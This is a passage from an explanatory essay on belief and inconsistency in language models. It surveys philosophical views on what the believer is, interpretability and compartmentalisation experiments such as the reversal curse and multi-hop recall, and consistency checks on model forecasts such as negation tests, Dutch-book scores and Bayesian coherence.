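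Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that probes can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not you believe it. A host might assume thirty guests when she buys food and twenty when she estimates ticket income. Her assumptions are inconsistent, but both are sensible precautions. If models only accept claims, conflicts between their answers in different settings needn't be faults. To tell whether models believe claims or only accept them, Friedman and Duede say, we would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see which changes the answers.

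### Beliefs that cannot change

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that uses "ought implies can" to determine what counts as a belief. On her view, a state is a belief only if you are obliged to give it up when you meet strong evidence against it. If you can't revise a state, you can't be obliged to, so it isn't a belief. The principle was used earlier to excuse believers from norms they can't meet, but here it would imply that an agent unable to revise any of its states isn't a believer at all.

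The argument seems to count against language models, because their weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use them. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model still learns within a conversation, so its states during that conversation can change in response to evidence. For instance, a model often does better on a new case when the prompt contains a few worked examples.

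Hofweber and colleagues think that norms of updating don't yet apply to language models, because a system without perception has nothing that clearly counts as evidence. When developers edit a model's beliefs from outside, the model isn't responding to reasons, though its beliefs ought to be consistent afterwards. This is right about editing but seems too strict about conversation. Hofweber and colleagues count what other people tell us as evidence, so when a user types in a description of a street map, that seems to be evidence for the model.

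### The network, the conversation and the character

The consistency norm applies only among the beliefs of one agent, so a husband and wife who disagree do not violate it. Even if something in a language model has beliefs, we need to know what has them before we can apply the norm. The same trained network serves many conversations at once, on different machines, and most of these conversations have no access to the others.

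In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, not to the network or the hardware. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar view as a reply to the objection that models are too unstable to have beliefs. On such a view, if you ask for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, you may be dealing with two agents that have different goals.

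The believer might also be a character, or *persona*. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) think the strongest candidates for a mind are a single conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole.

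Suppose someone asks the three questions about Princeton in three conversations and gets "yes" each time. If the believer is the network, or an Assistant that is present in all three, one believer has inconsistent beliefs. If each conversation is a separate believer, three believers disagree with each other. Even on that view, one believer is inconsistent if the user asks all three questions in the same conversation and gets the same answers. But if the believers are personas, and the user asks the model to play a flat-earther halfway through a conversation, a contradiction between the flat-earther and the Assistant doesn't make either of them inconsistent.

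Another view is that none of these candidates really believes anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. The inconsistency is a flaw in the stories, but nobody thinks Watson was irrational about where he had been shot. If the Assistant is a character in this sense, its contradictions may be flaws of the same kind.

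In many ordinary chats, the best candidate for the thing that has beliefs is a single conversation. Nadia's credences at home and at work had to agree because she made plans that covered both places. When two conversations share no memory, there are no plans that cover both, so this reason for consistency does not apply. But when software carries notes from one session to the next, or a model works on the same project for days, the agent may extend over many sessions, and a contradiction between two of them can spoil its plans.

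### Learning from inconsistent text

Hofweber and colleagues raise another difficulty, which they call a conflict of norms. A fine-tuned model is supposed to be truthful, which requires consistency, but it is also supposed to have learned its training text, which is inconsistent. If its answers conflict, it may have failed to be truthful or succeeded in learning that text.

The two tasks conflict less than this suggests. Suppose that 70% of people who write about whether Nassau Street runs east-west say it does, and 60% of those who write about whether it runs north-south say it does. A perfect predictor of such text would give "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the first question and 0.6 after the second. These probabilities are coherent as forecasts of what people write, since the two groups of writers can disagree, but incoherent as credences about the street, because it can't run both ways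 and they add up to 1.3. The conflict arises when the same probabilities have to be both forecasts of text and credences about the street, and the formula of Hofweber and colleagues uses them in both ways.

If the model really does have inconsistent beliefs, that is a defect whatever the source of the inconsistency. Someone who learned about Princeton from two contradictory guidebooks, and believed both, would have an excuse, but her beliefs still couldn't all be true. In Steinberger's terms, faithful learning affects appraisal but not evaluation.

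To find out whether fine-tuning makes models more coherent, Hofweber and colleagues say, we would have to control how inconsistent the training text is. Nobody can check the enormous collections that developers use, because consistency is too hard to test. Hase, Hofweber and others therefore trained a model from scratch in 2024 on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text, and they see this as largely supporting the view that rational norms have an effect on models. When the researchers updated the model with new information, it fell far short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

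The first result weakly supports that view. A model that simply predicted its training text well would also become more incoherent as the text did, so the result fits faithful learning at least as well as rationality. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, a model that has only been pre-trained on such text isn't subject to coherence norms anyway. A better test would be to fine-tune the model for truthfulness and see whether its credences became more coherent than its pre-training text.

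*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence and notes that developers don't explicitly train models to maintain one coherent set of probabilities. Without a measure of how incoherent the training text was, we can't tell whether existing models are more or less coherent than the text they were trained on.

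## Are language models compartmentalised?

Lewis needed only a reminder to combine his beliefs about Princeton, so compartmentalisation was a poor excuse for the contradiction. A language model would have a better excuse if it couldn't combine its information at all. Whether a model can do so depends on what keeps the information separate.

### Bananas and books

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to answer yes or no to whether bananas are yellow. It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red" it answered no. They had expected the model to work out the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

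Instead, the answer depended on *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group responded when the colour fitted the fruit, and another when it didn't. When the researchers weakened the internal signal for "yellow" and added one for "red", the answer changed from yes to no, although the text still said yellow. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had done the sum first.

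So Claude seems to have one way of producing the fact that bananas are yellow and another of checking a sentence that states it. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compared this to a book that says on page five that pizza is the best food and on page 17 that pasta is. He said it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

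I think the comparison claims more than the experiment shows. Two mechanisms can agree, as these presumably do about bananas. People also check claims without working out the answer. Kamath and colleagues point out that anyone can see that 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 is false without multiplying, because the number is far too big. Nobody would call someone who does this divided about 24 × 4. Claude can also check what it has written, because its output becomes part of the text it reads, whereas one page of a book has no effect on another.

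The Decoder adds that the two mechanisms aren't connected, which is a stronger claim than saying that researchers found no clear evidence of a connection. Anthropic has said that an earlier version of its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the researchers may have missed a connection.

Models can also give conflicting answers without keeping them in separate stores. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. Changing the internal signal that controlled the first answer also changed the second, about nine-tenths as effectively as it changed the first. So the models represented both colours in the same way. A different signal, at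 the point where the question was asked, selected which colour to report. In one model, removing the signal that selected Anna's belief cut correct answers about what she thinks from 96% to zero.

These models were fairly small, with 7 and 14 billion parameters (weights), and the beliefs were Anna's, not their own. But the experiment shows how a system can give two answers about one cup even when it can easily access both colours.

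### The same language learned eight times

A better candidate for a compartment is information that a model has stored twice. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, set up an artificial case where this could happen. They made up to eight copies of a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, so that "apple" was a separate token in each copy, and wrote each stretch of English training text in one of the copies. The grammar and subject matter were the same in all of them, but nothing marked which tokens matched.

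A model that discovered the match would have to learn English only once, but these models mostly didn't discover it. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a certain accuracy with eight vocabularies as with one. Learning every vocabulary from scratch might have taken eight times as many, so the model probably shared some of what it learned across vocabularies. Even after 131 billion tokens of training, models with more vocabularies predicted text less well, at sizes from about a million parameters to about a billion.

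When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values, a model with several vocabularies learned as quickly as a model with one. So the networks were capable of a better solution than the one training reached from an ordinary random start.

They also tried adding passages that gave the same text in two vocabularies, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with most numbers of vocabularies this did not improve their predictions on other text. They were like a bilingual student who can translate any sentence but still has to learn geography separately in each language. The added passages did help with a billion parameters and eight vocabularies, but only once translations made up half of the training data.

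Real languages give a model more ways to connect them, because they share names, numbers and borrowed words. Howe and Wingate therefore trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. A shared vocabulary worked only slightly better than separate ones, which suggests that small models share little between languages early in training.

In another test, a model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people, either from biographies alone or from biographies together with questions and answers. It could complete 83.8% of the facts in a biography after training on biographies alone, but only 18.8% after training on both formats, although it then answered the questions almost perfectly. When Howe and Wingate gave each format its own vocabulary, the figure for biographies rose to 51.5%. They explain this as competition for limited capacity.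 They had chosen the number of people so that the model couldn't easily memorise everything, so the test is stronger evidence of limited capacity than of compartmentalisation, even though the model could use a fact in one format and not in the other.

Howe and Wingate ran most of these experiments only once, and they accept that compartments may disappear in larger models. There is some evidence that compartments shrink. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both language-specific circuits and circuits shared across languages, and that the shared ones are more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. But compartments haven't disappeared altogether. Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 study by Goldman and others in which leading models that answered without written reasoning consistently failed to recall, in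 one language, facts that Wikipedia gives only in another.

This division most resembles, of those in this section, the separate stores that Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute to people. They think people file information under the setting where they learned it. A model divided this way could also store a claim in English and its negation in Chinese. Howe and Wingate didn't test for that, since they measured only prediction and recall.

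### Reversing a fact

Models can also fail to connect information within a single language. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Given the description in such a sentence, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. It did no better when the name came first in training and it had to produce the name from the description. In that case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither paraphrasing the training sentences nor adding other facts stated in both orders helped.

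Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a later model, about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those same parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

When the original sentence was in the prompt, however, models could easily reverse it. So they were able to infer "B is A" from "A is B", but they didn't do so during training for the facts they were learning.

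More recent models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed on 95–98% of the facts. But the researchers counted a model as *knowing* a fact only if it could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. Without written reasoning, the leading models failed this test on a quarter to a third of the facts.

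For facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the questions that followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% of the reversed ones. When it wrote out its reasoning, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

This problem is milder than the one in 2023, but the tests differ. Facts on Wikipedia may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the training text. Berglund and colleagues ruled this out by inventing their facts. So we can't tell from GPT-5's score whether it could reverse a fact that appeared in its training text in only one order.

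These models resemble Lucille, who couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child but said yes when asked whether it was Gretl. They have the information, but can use it only when asked in certain ways. Writing out their reasoning also let the reasoning models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a person searching for a word on the tip of the tongue.

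### Two steps without writing anything down

A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it might also get the answer right without recalling either fact, because her name and "United States" often occur close together in text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

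*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes another way to exclude such shortcuts, by training models on invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts unless they wrote out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one without doing so. Models can also take two steps internally when both facts are familiar. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, Austin.

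This is hard for a network because it processes text in a fixed series of layers. It has to retrieve "Texas" early enough for the later layers to use it in retrieving "Austin". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models often retrieve the linking item correctly and then fail to use it.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tried to fix this with a network that runs through its layers twice and passes the linking item to the second run as if it were a word in the text. They tested it on questions whose linking item hadn't appeared in any two-step question during training. A standard network answered almost none of these, while two of the three versions of the new design answered almost all of them. But Zhang and Chen had trained those versions only to predict answers. When they trained the network to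 predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

Ordinary models still have trouble with multi-step questions in 2026. *Omanic* (2026) reports that direct answers to these questions were right only about 60% of the time, even when the model had every fact right. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions where the model could answer both parts.

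Language models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. Suppose a prompt gives the birth years of three people, names three others and which of the first three each shares a birth year with, and asks when one of the others was born. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got at best about 50% of such questions right, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models are small by current standards and had to answer immediately.

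The models are more like Joe, who has all the information about his thirteen cartons of eggs but hasn't multiplied to get the total, so I wouldn't call this a compartment.

### Bringing the information together

A model can get around the problem with layers by writing down the first step. Once "Texas" is part of the text, the network starts again at its first layer with "Texas" as input, and only one step remains. Similarly, if a model's conflicting answers are both in the context window, its attention heads can carry information from one to the other, much as the people in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiment could compare their answers once they saw them on one screen. The model may still fail to detect the conflict.

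Text that a model reads during a conversation can also change its answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models read articles on a topic, or looked for material themselves, and their stated beliefs shifted as they read more. The same model can therefore state different beliefs in two conversations only because it has read different text in each.

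Tools let a model look up what it can't recall. *Co-LMLM* (2026) goes further by training a model to keep facts in an outside database instead of its weights and fetch them when needed. If someone corrects an entry, every later conversation that fetches it gets the correction, but two entries could still contradict each other. Saved notes from earlier conversations work similarly, but they help only if the software puts the right note into the current context.

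Developers can also train the model further. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This made the models far better at reversing facts. Berglund and colleagues had added examples that stated other facts in both orders, which did not work. Reverse training may have worked because it supplies the missing direction for each fact. The translations in Howe and Wingate's experiment show, however, that a model can learn how two bodies of information correspond without merging them.

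### One pass, one conversation and the trained system

What a model can reconcile depends on whether we consider a single *forward pass*, a conversation or the whole trained system. A forward pass is one run through the network, which takes the text so far and produces probabilities for the next token. A conversation consists of many passes, each of which can use the text that earlier ones produced. The trained system consists of the weights used in every conversation, plus any tools and saved notes.

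Suppose training has left a model disposed to answer yes to each of Lewis's three claims about Princeton. If someone asks only whether the street and the railway are parallel, and wants a one-word answer, the model has very little opportunity to recall the other two claims and work out the geometry. In a longer conversation, it could write out all three claims, identify the conflict, and retract one. But its weights would stay the same, so in a new conversation it might well answer yes to all three again. Lewis's own correction lasted after he made it. For the model's correction to last, the developers would have to retrain it, or the software would have to save the correction and supply it in later conversations.

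Two simultaneous conversations use the same weights but share no working state, so they differ from human compartments. Lewis travelled from the street to the train, and something he saw on the way could have made him compare his two maps. What a model says in one conversation cannot affect the other unless a user or some software carries the text across. The conversations are more like two students who learned from the same textbooks and are sitting an exam in separate rooms.

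If the believer is a single conversation, as it seems to be in many ordinary chats, then "ought implies can" concerns what the model can do in that conversation. A model that has room to write out its reasoning isn't excused from reconciling two of its answers just because it couldn't do so in one forward pass. It has a better excuse when the user insists on an immediate one-word answer, just as Watson had one when he had only seconds to solve Moriarty's problem.

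## How is inconsistency in language models measured, and what has been found?

In a *consistency check*, a tester asks a language model logically related questions and scores whether the answers fit together. The tester usually asks each question in a separate conversation so that no answer can influence another. The tester has to know how the questions are related, but not which answers are true.

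Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models that outperform people, since nobody can reliably grade those models' answers. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating the board makes no difference to who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and across 200,000 such positions, rotation changed its score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. When Fluri and colleagues deliberately searched for inconsistencies instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many, so the measured failure rate depends partly on how hard testers search for failures.

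The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when they made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

### Six relations between questions

Here $F(p)$ is the probability a model gives to $p$, which may or may not be its credence in $p$. The same formulas apply to yes-or-no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Relation | What should hold | A common way to score violations |
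|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: $p$ and $q$ ask the same thing | $F(p) = F(q)$ | $\lvert F(p) - F(q) \rvert$ |
| Negation | $F(p) + F(\neg p) = 1$ | $\lvert F(p) + F(\neg p) - 1 \rvert$ |
| Implication: $p$ entails $q$ | $F(p) \le F(q)$ | $F(p) - F(q)$, if positive |
| Conjunction and disjunction | $F(p) + F(q) = F(p \text{ and } q) + F(p \text{ or } q)$ | Profit from a Dutch book |
| Conditional probability | $F(p)\,F(q \mid p) = F(p \text{ and } q)$ | Difference between the two sides |
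| Turns of a dialogue | All the answers could be true together | Share of dialogues with a conflict |

### Paraphrase

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions from two factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times. The researchers discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that it meant the same thing. They also removed randomness from sampling, so that only the wording varied.

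Average accuracy on the rewordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions. But in up to 47% of the sets of rewordings, a model gave conflicting answers, meaning answers that received at least two different grades. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 30% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 8% on the mathematics set MATH-500. Differences in grades can leave average accuracy unchanged if the gains and losses cancel out. On one factual dataset, Qwen 3 1.7B scored the same with its answers to the original questions as with its most common answers across all the wordings, even though the two answers got different grades on 23% of the questions.

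Some of these conflicts are not contradictions. Answers to factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a model that answered one wording and declined to answer another counted as conflicting. Two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

Some rewordings may also have changed the question. Human annotators agreed that the questions in 92–98% of a sample of pairs had exactly the same meaning. If 4% of rewordings were faulty, nearly 20% of sets of five would contain at least one faulty rewording. But Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checking. They also found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more stable.

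### Negation and implication

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for probabilities on 175 questions about future events and on the negation of each. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and the researchers counted a strong violation when the sum was off by more than 0.2. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 53% of the pairs and GPT-4 on 11%.

A test of something close to implication used forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, so a forecast for 2032 shouldn't be lower than one for 2028. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 42% of these questions and GPT-4 on 16%.

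Making a model more consistent in one respect doesn't necessarily make it more consistent in others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, strong violations of negation fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17%.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested consistency with 350 families of five questions each. One family starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and includes versions with two and three negations. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the starting questions correctly, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. With more reasoning, it got all five right in 85.4% of them.

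Gu and Chen call this second figure consistency, but it also measures accuracy, because a family passes only if every answer is correct. With more reasoning, the larger GPT-5.4's score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% of families. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. It gave that answer to 24 of the 50 starting questions, so much of the drop reflects plain mistakes as well as conflicts between versions.

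Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models open questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their answers more often when they were more confident of the original one. People rarely ask what isn't the capital of a country, so the models may sometimes have answered the question a user more likely meant.

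### Four forecasts that conflict only together

Suppose a model gives event $A$ a probability of 0.6, event $B$ 0.5, both happening 0.2, and at least one happening 0.7. These forecasts pass every pairwise check, since "both" is less likely than either event alone and "at least one" is more likely. Any *three* of the four are also coherent, much as any two of Lewis's beliefs about Princeton could have been true together.

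To find the conflict, imagine a ticket on each forecast that pays \$1 if the forecast event happens.

| What happens | Tickets on $A$ and $B$ pay | Tickets on "both" and "at least one" pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | \$2 | \$2 |
| Exactly one event | \$1 | \$1 |
| Neither event | \$0 | \$0 |

The two pairs of tickets always pay the same amount, so they should cost the same:

$$P(A) + P(B) = P(\text{both}) + P(\text{at least one}).$$

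But the model's forecasts price the tickets on $A$ and $B$ at \$1.10 and the other pair at 90 cents. Anyone who buys the cheaper pair and sells the more expensive one at these prices is certain to make 20 cents. As with Nadia's tickets on rain, the sure loss is a sign of a fault in the forecasts, even if nobody ever bets.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, included this equation among ten checks. They scored all ten in the same unit, the profit a trader could guarantee in a market that starts at the model's prices and adjusts as the trader buys and sells. For negation the profit is

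$$-2 \log\Big(\sqrt{F(p)\,(1 - F(\neg p))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(p))\,F(\neg p)}\Big).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum equally far from 1, but they score 0.057 because 0.01 is eleven times smaller than the 0.11 the negation should get. The four forecasts above score about 0.023, so they fail.

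### Searching for the best bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the most profitable set of bets against all of a model's forecasts at once. This can find conflicts that a tester would miss by checking only a list of equations the forecasts should satisfy.

They start by listing every possible outcome. For the four forecasts there are four: both events, only $A$, only $B$, and neither. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the model's forecast for event $i$. The bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The score is

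$$\max_{\sum_i \lvert b_i \rvert \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest that profit can be under any allowed choice of stakes. The cap on total stakes keeps larger bets from raising the score. This is a *linear programme*, because the profits and the cap can be written as weighted sums with limits on them, and standard software can solve it.

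In the example, the best stakes are to sell a quarter of a ticket on each of $A$ and $B$ and buy a quarter of a ticket on each of the other two events. The profit is a quarter of 20 cents, so the score is 0.05. The score is also the size of the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, if we measure a change by the largest move in any one forecast. Moving each forecast by 0.05 gives 0.55, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.75, which are coherent.

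The method catches every conflict among the forecasts, but it has to list every possible outcome, and the number of outcomes can double with each yes-or-no question added. Adding a question can also raise the score but never lower it, so a model's scores on two different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

### Fifteen models and a hundred forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar showed each model a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and asked for the probability of each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date.

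The 15 models included three versions of GPT-5.6, five Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six models whose weights anyone can download. Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would typically require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned.

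The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added questions about combinations of their returns, the score rose by 0.0024, an increase larger than the original average score. Sets in which some events together made up another event still scored higher when the number of questions was fixed at eight, so having more questions was not the only cause.

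Irrelevant details sometimes raised the score about tenfold. The researchers added one of seven notes to the prompt, and most of the notes increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. The gut-feeling note could cause incoherence because it accompanied every question, so a model that moved towards 70% would do so both for an event and for its negation.

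Putting all 14 questions in one prompt, where the model could reconcile its forecasts, reduced incoherence almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues asked whether the consistency of forecasts could be used to judge their accuracy before the outcomes were known. They tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all had answers by the time of the study.

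Forecasters that were more consistent tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between overall inconsistency and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the question set and scoring method. For the check that $F(p)\,F(q \mid p) = F(p \text{ and } q)$, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. For the negation check, it was at least 0.60 on questions from forecasting websites but negative on questions from news articles.

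There were few forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, though less strongly, at 0.38 and 0.55. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in their stock forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models, but some of those models may have learned the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy.

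A forecaster can also pass several checks with uninformative answers. If it always answers 50%, it passes the checks for paraphrase and negation and even the equation for four forecasts. It fails the conditional check, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them fit its answers to related questions. This reduced violations of the checks they used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. That is compatible with Joyce's argument, because moving to suitable coherent forecasts improves the total score for all the related questions but can still worsen the forecast for any one of them.

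Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. They trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and to revise the forecasts together. Consistency violations fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning and not just on making the forecasts consistent.

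### Conditional probability and updating

*Bayes' theorem* says how evidence should change a credence. For two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, it requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is how far the evidence moves the agent, and the right side is how far it should. Suppose a model initially treats Shakespeare as four times as likely as Jane Austen to be a speaker's favourite author. It treats a remark about enjoying social observers as eight times as likely to come from someone who prefers Austen than from someone who prefers Shakespeare. After the remark, it should treat Austen as twice as likely as Shakespeare. If it still treats Shakespeare as twice as likely, it has moved in the right direction, but only a third of the way on the logarithmic scale.

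In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) calculated both sides for 6,460 cases like this from the probabilities that models assigned to words. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the two sides. It rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

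A correlation can't detect every failure to update properly, because a model that always moved exactly a third of the required distance would score a perfect 1. All of the models moved too little, and even the 15-billion-parameter Qwen moved only about half as far as it should have. The study also covered only pre-trained models, which on Hofweber and colleagues' view have no beliefs to update. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since applied the same coefficient to models playing games, using both the beliefs they state and beliefs read from their internal activity.

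Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a related rule. Suppose a model thinks a news source is careful with probability 0.7. It gives the source's claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78.$$

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some other models had much larger gaps, especially on questions that involved several linked claims and gave the evidence in words such as "usually".

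He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that depended on the wording from gaps that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from changes in wording, while much more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap more than Gemini's.

### Answers across a conversation

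In twenty questions, one player secretly chooses something and answers yes-or-no questions while the other tries to guess it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play the chooser, with ten numbers or ten objects to pick from. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the real game. The *drift rate* is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns.

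| Model | Drift rate with numbers | Drift rate with objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |

In almost every game, the reported choice changed at least once, but this didn't always lead to a contradiction. Luo and colleagues used another model to check the answers for contradictions, and it found none in GPT-4o's games but some in 81% of DeepSeek's games with numbers.

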